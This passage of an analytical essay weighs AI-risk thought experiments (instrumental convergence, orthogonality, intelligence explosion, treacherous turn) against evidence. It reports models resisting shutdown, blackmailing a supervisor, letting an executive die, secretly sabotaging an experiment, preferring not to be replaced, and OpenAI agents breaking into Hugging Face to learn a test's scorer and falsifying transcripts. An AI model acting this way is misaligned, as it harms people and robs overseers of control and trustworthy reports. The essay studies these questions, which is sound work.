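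Thorstad also asks whether the problem would be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can move around forever but never leave. If we replace shutdown with nine such states, each with its own random value, the best of all twelve outcomes is in Dreamland with probability 3/4. Most agents should then go to Dreamland voluntarily, by the same counting argument that was used to predict resistance to shutdown.

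An intelligent agent might not care how many sheep it had counted. If all nine states have the same value, they count as one outcome, and staying on is again best with probability 3/4. So we can't predict behaviour just by counting states. We also need to know which differences matter to the agent, which is a premise about its goals.

Tarsney's first result avoids part of this difficulty because it compares sets of lotteries rather than counting states. An agent that stays outside Dreamland and can still enter later without losing anything has every option it would have inside, and more. But it could choose to enter a moment later, so the result doesn't show that it would stay outside permanently.

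Finally, Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped them, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of rearrangements that favour a crime from a half to three-quarters, but it hardly changes his chance of becoming a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and moral understanding rather than at random. He thinks a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained in reasonably good environments, could likewise come to prefer shutdown reliably.

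Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we know nothing else about it, and that we do know something, because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Extending the theorems to retargetable procedures doesn't fully answer Thorstad either. It replaces a count of reward functions with a count of settings, and training may make some settings far more likely than others.

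The count is more useful against someone who assumes that an AI system will accept shutdown unless its designers make it resist. If we knew nothing about a system's goals, we would have no reason to expect it to prefer the one outcome that shutdown leads to. Thorstad is confident that he would not rob anyone because of what he knows about his own values and how people acquire them. To be equally confident about an AI system, we would need comparable evidence about how training shapes its goals.

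## Other AI risk scenarios sorted by what they start from

Instrumental convergence is about what an agent would do to achieve its goals. The case for worrying about AI also depends on which goals a very intelligent machine could have, how quickly machines could improve themselves, and whether we could trust a machine that behaved well. Each question has a well-known scenario, which we can classify as we did Einstein's elevator, by checking what it assumes, whether critics accept the phenomenon, and whether the conclusion follows or is only postulated.

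### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his 2012 paper, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a machine much cleverer than us could still pursue paperclips, though many people expect it to be wiser too, and so to see that paperclips don't matter. As Bales and colleagues explain, the thesis rests on his definition of intelligence as skill at choosing means to an end, which doesn't determine what the end is.

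A player of ordinary chess tries to trap the enemy king, while a player of suicide chess tries to lose all her own pieces. The rules differ a little, but a program that is good at looking many moves ahead can play either game if we change which positions it counts as wins. Similarly, if we changed the paperclip maximiser's goal to making staples, it would plan just as well. The argument therefore covers many goals, though not quite all of them, because a machine whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

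The thought experiment behind the orthogonality thesis is direct, because even critics accept that skill at planning doesn't fix a planner's goal. It entitles us to believe that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal is possible. One coherent case is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't show how common such cases would be. The thesis could still be true even if people built a thousand superintelligent machines and all of them were kind.

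The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept the orthogonality thesis if intelligence means skill at choosing means. But another premise is that a superintelligence could escape our control, and they think this would take a general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. A machine whose goal is to win at Go can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off. If it is clever enough to outwit humanity, it should also be able to ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They conclude that the argument is invalid, but not that AI is safe.

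One reply is that a machine could ask this question and not care about the answer, just as a con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Bales and colleagues add that people have threatened large parts of humanity without first examining their goals in the way Müller and Cannon describe, so general intelligence doesn't reliably prevent such behavior. These examples give less support to the idea that a machine could have bizarre goals, since tyrants have mostly wanted familiar things such as power and revenge.

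We can also restate the argument without the word "intelligence". Bales and colleagues focus on whether a system is very good at tasks that help it gain power, such as spreading misinformation, designing weapons or making money on the stock market. These tasks all take skill at choosing means, so the restated argument no longer uses one word in two senses. We would still have to show that a system could become that good at them without the kind of reflection that might change its goals. Critics deny this, so a thought experiment that assumes it is at best conjectural.

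### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design better machines than we can. Good thought that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark and explains why the explosion might not happen.

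The first part of Good's argument is secure because it follows from his description of the machine. The machine could plausibly also improve on its own design, since humans produced that design and the machine is a better designer than they are. But an intelligence explosion requires the improvements to continue without shrinking too fast, and Good's premise doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, and its first redesign adds 10.

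- If each gain is half the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Their total never exceeds 20, twice the first gain, so no machine ever gets past 120.
- If each gain is 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit. It is about 159 after ten redesigns and about 11,600 after fifty.

Both cases fit Good's story, because every machine designs a better one. Even unlimited growth may be too slow to count as an explosion. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. But shrinking gains might be enough to put machines far ahead of us. If getting far ahead takes only 15 points, the machines in the first case get there in two redesigns.

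The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing premise. His proportionality thesis says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bales and colleagues point out that his argument only needs this to hold until machines are far beyond human level, and that the improvements could take years. But they also ask whether the thesis makes sense. If we can only rank minds from less to more intelligent, saying that one is 10% more intelligent than another is meaningless. We ignored this difficulty when we used a scale starting at 100.

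Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to define. It doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a system to a given level of ability. Greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can help researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster improvements arrive when efficiency is 1% higher.

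- If they arrive less than 1% faster, efficiency grows by a smaller percentage each year.
- If they arrive exactly 1% faster, the percentage stays the same.
- If they arrive more than 1% faster, the percentage rises, even without more human researchers or more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Growth can therefore be unlimited without accelerating in this sense. In our second series, each gain is exactly 10% of the current level, so growth is steady if every redesign takes the same time.

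Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the feedback is now. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so each time efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep up the pace. By their figures, doubling efficiency raises a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, by about 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore make AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

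They put the actual figure at around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, so 4.5 points make research only about one and a half times as productive. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could reach the threshold soon. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports vary a lot. In one survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while a report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4.

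Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can only help improve one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, the other still uses 50 units, so overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They add that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at the rest of the work people do.

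Good's thought experiment is therefore direct only up to the claim that his machine could design better machines than we can. The step from there to an explosion is mediative, because it requires a theory of how the gains change. We should believe in the explosion only as far as we trust that theory and the measurements we put into it.

### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, because we would stop it if it didn't, and turns against us once it is strong enough to win. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, explains how training could lead to similar behaviour. A system might learn what its training rewards, and that training will change it if it scores badly. If it has a different goal and wants to keep that goal, it has a reason to score well.

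Suppose misbehaving during training is worth 1 to the system, but training then removes its goal. If it behaves, it gets nothing now but has a probability *q* of being able to pursue its goal after release, which is worth 100. Behaving is better for it whenever 100*q* is greater than 1, so a 2% chance is enough.

This version is mediative. It assumes an agent that has a goal that extends beyond its training, knows that it is in training, and expects a better opportunity to pursue the goal later. Anyone who thinks a system is like this should expect it to behave well in training and should not be reassured when it does. But the story doesn't show that any real system is like this.

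The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt works through deceptive alignment in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, starting from the assumption that the system is a perfect optimiser. He says he is usually sceptical of such thought experiments at first. Some of his scepticism goes away when he considers that AI systems often gain unplanned abilities as they get bigger. The rest comes from ways the thought experiment doesn't match neural networks.

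A nervous tester might reason in the other direction. She sees a system pass every test and suggests that it is hiding its real goal. Nobody disputes that the system behaved well, but she postulates deception to explain it, so we should treat her argument as conjectural. An obvious rival explanation is that the system has good goals.

Suppose before testing she thinks there is a 60% chance that the system has good goals, a 30% chance that it is openly bad, and a 10% chance that it is deceptive. It then passes tests that any openly bad system would fail and the other two kinds would pass. She should now think there is about an 86% chance that it is good and a 14% chance that it is deceptive. The tests were worth doing, since they cut the chance of bad goals from 40% to 14%. But she still thinks good goals are six times as likely as deception.

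More tests will help if deceptive systems sometimes slip up. If a deceptive system gives itself away in one test out of 1,000 on average, it has a 5% chance of passing another 3,000. After that many passes, the chance that the system is deceptive falls from 14% to about 0.8%. But if a deceptive system can recognise tests and never slips up in them, 3,000 more passes should leave her estimate at 14%.

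Her conclusion then depends mainly on how likely she thought deception was beforehand, and people disagree widely about this. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that long-term goals and awareness of being an AI in training are very unlikely to emerge in the first stage of training. He thinks they could emerge later, but deception would require several properties to develop in a particular order, which he also considers unlikely.

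*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* takes a much more worried view, and its author found it hard to name a simple experiment on the models of the time that would change that view much. The essay compares us to aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years and want to know whether the humans will conquer them, but can only experiment on mice. It makes this comparison because models then lacked the creativity and awareness needed to deceive their trainers, so the comparison becomes weaker as models gain these abilities.

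### Thought experiments as a third anchor

If experiments on current systems can miss future dangers, we need other ways to predict them. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), Steinhardt recommends comparing future AI systems with several "anchors", or classes of things they might resemble. Current AI systems are the obvious anchor, but we can't tell from them which new abilities will appear as systems grow. Humans are a second anchor, because future systems will probably learn to do things that humans do well and current systems do badly. But comparisons with humans are often less accurate than they seem.

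Steinhardt's third anchor is the ideal optimiser, which includes the paperclip maximiser. He values it because it leads to predictions that the other two don't. He thinks other thought experiments can also provide anchors. For example, he asks what would happen if an AI agent did most of its learning while people were using it rather than in training. Its behaviour might then depend less on what its training had rewarded and more on whatever drives it happened to have. The change could be sudden, because a system can learn much faster in use than in training.

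He is less confident that thought experiments can get the details right. Early ones imagined a single AI system far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a range of abilities. Later ones describe systems in terms of "goals" and "objectives", which he doubts will fit real systems neatly. He thinks researchers who rely on ideal optimisers pay too little attention to how neural networks learn, and are too pessimistic as a result.

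In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current AI systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. He thinks it would also be reasonable to give thought experiments twice the weight of current systems, but not to give either five times the weight of the other. A reader objected that future systems will probably be like humans in some ways and unlike them in others, so it is hard to choose weights without a specific question. Steinhardt agreed that the right weights depend on the question.

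Suppose we want to know how likely a certain failure is. Current systems suggest 1%, complex systems suggest 5%, and a thought experiment suggests 40%. With Steinhardt's three main weights, the average is

(4 × 1% + 3 × 5% + 2 × 40%) / 9 = 11%.

If the thought experiment is mediative, the failure may be certain in the imagined case but less likely in real systems. If there is a 40% chance that real systems will be enough like the imagined one, and the failure wouldn't happen otherwise, the right figure for the thought experiment is 40%. Using 100% would wrongly raise the average to about 24%.

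If a hypothesis comes from one of Steinhardt's three main anchors and he can't firmly rule it out after an hour's thought, he thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it. That is enough to make the hypothesis worth investigating, as with a good conjectural thought experiment.

### Could a model test the argument for extinction?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. We can't safely test it by experiment. A mathematical model might be an alternative, and they ask what it would have to include.

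A model can be useful without being realistic in every way. Suppose someone argues that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model that tests this argument must include the Moon's motion but can leave out its craters. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each premise of an argument for extinction risk from AI.

| Premise | What a model must include | An example that fails |
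|---|---|---|
| We can't specify our values perfectly | Things like happiness and harm that are not just built-in labels | A game with two actions called "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a badly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the agent can change or take apart almost completely | A virtual conference centre made of fixed objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe |
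| A powerful agent could get around restrictions | At least one way to do so | A copy of the earth built in the computer game Minecraft |

To illustrate the last premise, they imagine drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It might also find a method nobody had thought of. A model that includes only the escapes its designer foresaw can't test this possibility.

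For a rigorous proof, experts must also find the agent's best strategies in the model and show that they are close to optimal. They can do this for simple models and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world. Each feature in the table makes the task harder. Our four-outcome shutdown case was easy to solve, but "shutdown" was only a label in it, and it contained no people who could die. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model with all the necessary features might be too complex to analyse. Since experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI, they suggest that current scientific methods could fail to detect the danger even if it is real.

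They raise this as a possibility but don't prove it. They also suggest dividing the argument into smaller questions and studying each in a simpler model. One model could test whether an agent would disable a restriction, and another whether it would take its surroundings apart for resources. But the results would support the whole argument only if the same system could meet the conditions of both models at once.

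Steinhardt is more hopeful about experiments. In *More Is Different for AI*, he writes that his biggest disagreement with the philosophical approach is that he thinks we can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones. His view and that of Kovarik and colleagues could both be right, since such experiments might show how readily an agent gets around restrictions without showing whether a much more powerful agent would cause human extinction.

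## What observed AI behaviour can and cannot confirm

Researchers can put an AI system in a situation like the chess robot's and watch what happens, which they cannot do with Newton's spheres in an empty universe. Their observations can bear on a thought experiment at three points.

1. **The phenomenon.** We can check whether the imagined behaviour ever occurs.
2. **The fit of the theory.** We can check whether a real system has the features that the background theory assumes, such as a goal that lies in the future.
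3. **The explanation.** We can check whether the proposed explanation predicts the behaviour better than its rivals do.

A mediative argument depends mainly on whether its theory fits the system it is applied to. If a real system lets people switch it off, we should conclude that it fails at least one of the four premises of the argument about maximisers, not that the derivation was wrong. A conjectural argument requires both that the phenomenon occurs and that the proposed explanation of it is correct.

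The explanation for a behaviour is usually the hardest part to check. Suppose a system resists shutdown, and we think two explanations are equally likely. Either staying on helps it finish its task, or it has learned to behave like the AI characters in stories. If both explanations give an 80% chance of resistance, seeing it resist leaves each at 50%. We learn more by taking the task away. The task explanation might now give only a 10% chance of resistance, while the story explanation still gives 80%. If the system resists again, the probability of the task explanation falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

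### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment* in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes its best-known scenario. Claude could work out from a company's fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

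So the phenomenon can occur, at least in a simulation. The results are also evidence on whether the theory fits these models, since they can represent being switched off and an ordinary chess program can't. Lawfare quotes GPT-4.5 reasoning about an "imminent threat of termination to my existence" before it drafted its blackmail email.

The experimenters varied the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately, which lets us compare explanations. In one version, they gave the models no explicit goal, removed any conflict with the company's plans, and said the replacement would have the same goals as the current model. Most models still blackmailed the executive.

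Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain this. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of achieving its goal, and a replacement with the same goal would have an 80% chance. A system that cares only about the goal should prefer to be replaced. Some models doubted that the new system would have the same goals, and that doubt does give an agent an instrumental reason to survive. But others mostly reasoned that shutting them down must be bad because they had been good for the company.

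Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, discuss other explanations. The scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the model may have been solving what looked like a puzzle. It may also have been playing a role. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has significant limitations, not that the danger is unlikely.

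If models with a clear goal had accepted replacement even when it would defeat that goal, this would have been evidence against Goal Pursuit, Thorstad's claim that agents are likely to pursue convergent means. It would not have been evidence against his weaker claim that such means would help agents achieve their goals. The experiment does not test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### What retraining revealed

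In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, rather than Anthropic accidentally rewarding something like it. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not teach the model how to behave when it could use tools to act on its own. Without that guidance, they think, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character would.

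In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. Staying switched on is equally useful under any name, so instrumental reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. Training models on invented stories about AI systems behaving well, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

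A defender of instrumental convergence can accept all this. The stories and documents may have made the models care more about harming people, which was enough to stop the coffee robot from pressing its button. Even the effect of the name could have this explanation, if training had tied the model's scruples to the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues therefore show that training affects how often a model resorts to blackmail, but they do not show whether it reasons about means and ends when it does.

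A model can also learn from text alone to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on written answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. An AI auditor then talked to the model in 36 scenarios, and an AI judge scored its self-preserving reasoning and actions from 1 to 10. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its continuation but did not refuse or deceive. A learned habit is therefore a serious rival explanation, though arguing for survival is much milder than blackmail.

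Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. This is weaker evidence of a general improvement for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations unlike those in its training, much more often than Opus 4.5 did. The later models' perfect scores are stronger evidence, although their training data may have included descriptions of the published scenario.

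### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In another experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that they counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

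The experimenters then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the instructions said that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received ambiguous instructions. When they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. In another version, they requested shutdown only after the model had finished its problems, and all three models complied every time. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated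 the shutdown notice as possibly part of the puzzle.

The reply is strong evidence that these models had no powerful desire to survive for its own sake. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a desire. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this sort of behaviour to a system pursuing a goal when it has tools and understands its situation, not to a survival instinct. Russell's robot has no reason to resist shutdown once it has delivered the coffee, and the models that had finished their problems didn't resist either.

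The two explanations therefore overlap. A model told to solve the problems and to allow shutdown may prioritise the problems because it thinks the user wants that. It then has an instrumental reason to stay on, even though it is trying to obey. Its motive matters for safety, because a clearer instruction can correct a model that is trying to obey, but a model with its own goal might disregard the instruction. A better test would give a model a lasting goal through training, make it obvious that the user wanted shutdown anyway, and check whether the model allowed it.

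The experiment shows that some models resist shutdown in this situation. It also suggests that the theory partly fits them, since they could recognise that shutdown would interrupt their task. It doesn't show whether they misunderstood the user or put the task above what the user wanted. If they had resisted just as often after finishing their problems, that would have counted against the instrumental explanation and in favour of a survival drive or a habit. If they had all accepted shutdown mid-task without being told to comply, that would have counted against Goal Pursuit.

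Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could be evidence against widespread resistance. The second point is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most runs with the earlier, less clear instructions.

### Asking a model whether to replace it

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models without threatening to shut any of them down. Each model was told about a system in use and a possible replacement that scored slightly better on average, then asked whether to switch. It answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. The paper counted it as self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but switching in the second, because the evidence was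 the same both times.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. They also varied within a model family, from 20.3% for GPT-5.1 to 61.3% for GPT-5.2.

A lawyer who argues for whichever side hires her would score 100% on this test without caring who won. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking the models to judge as outsiders. Models usually agreed with this outside judgement when playing the replacement, but the most biased models often disagreed with it when playing the current system. The bias therefore appears in the current system's role. But a lawyer with a weak case would also disagree with a neutral judge, so the test establishes that there is a bias, but not what causes it.

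Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system reduced the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% in one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7% in a version of it that reasons at length before answering. Instrumental reasoning could explain this, since a fine-tuned version is more likely to share the current system's goals, but so could a learned preference for products from the same family. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models and real scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, though Claude had the stronger scores.

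Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let other models replace it, even some that scored lower. An agent pursuing its own goal would not normally hand over to a less capable successor. This counts against Goal Pursuit for that model in that role, though Migliarini and colleagues suspect its safety training had made it too deferential.

In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models also acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others or may be generally averse to harming other agents. The usual argument from instrumental convergence concerns an agent's own survival, so it explains this behaviour only if the other model is useful to the agent. If models preserve others that are of no use to them, the behaviour must have another cause, which could also be part of the reason they try to preserve themselves.

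### From one scenario to a frequency

*Agentic Misalignment* also tested whether models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Fortune (2025) reports that most were willing to do so when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". Even in a contrived set-up, a single genuine case refutes the claim that current models would never act this way, but it doesn't show how often they will.

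In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated situations in which newer models would misbehave. In one, an AI agent in a research laboratory had objected to an experiment because it thought the experiment would stop a model from withdrawing its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten other models never interfered secretly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates because they adapted the scenario to some models and not others.

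Suppose researchers search through 500 scenarios, and a model misbehaves 95% of the time in one and never in the rest. They would naturally publish the one where it misbehaved. The average over all 500 is only 0.19%, but that isn't the rate in ordinary use either, because people don't use AI systems in situations drawn evenly from the researchers' list.

We also need to know how often similar situations arise. If one task in a million resembles the published scenario, a 95% rate produces 95 cases in 100 million tasks. If one task in a thousand does, it produces 95,000. The experiment can't be used to tell which is true, because its result would be 95% either way. Ordinary use may also contain dangerous situations the researchers didn't think of, so the true rate could be higher than their scenario suggests as well as lower.

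A result of zero needs similar care, because a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs still has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of behaving well in all 20. Models may also behave differently when they identify a scenario as a possible test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether identifying a possible test made a difference.

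### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. The test was not designed to find out whether they would attack an outside company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. It judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

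Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They believed that the scorer would check how they had got the answer as well as whether it was right, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents' plan still made sense given what they believed.

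Knowing how the test was scored looks like a convergent means because agents with many different tasks all sought it, but those agents also shared the goal of passing. This knowledge is useful to almost any agent that wants a good score, while Bostrom's thesis is about means that serve a much wider range of goals. A student who cares only about understanding the subject, for example, has less use for the marking scheme than one who wants a high mark. The agents did gain something closer to Bostrom's idea of resources, because by working together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

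A habit learned in training could also explain the attack. Agents can earn a high score by finding out how the scoring works, so reinforcement learning could train them to look for the scorer whenever they get stuck, without working out each time whether this will help. The two explanations are compatible, since training would have rewarded the habit because looking for the scorer was useful.

Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, unless it hoped the group would find a way to rescue that score. Otherwise, it must have cared about the group's success or learned to cooperate.

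METR couldn't determine how training had contributed, because its investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. The evidence about motive also has weaknesses. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it says these agents are often unreliable. It also found that the OpenAI agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

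The incident confirms that AI agents can do serious unauthorised things outside a simulation as a means to an end. It also suggests that the theory partly fits them, since they planned ahead, and METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. But it doesn't show that they wanted power beyond what they needed to pass, because an agent with a passing score might have no further use for a company's computers.

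According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, as we would expect if they were reasoning about means to an end. If agents with easy tasks had been just as likely to start, that would have counted against this explanation. To separate reasoning from habit, researchers could give similar agents difficult tasks in a sealed environment and tell them, credibly, that nobody will score the results. Agents that seek information about the scorer only in order to pass should then stop looking for it, while agents acting from habit might continue.
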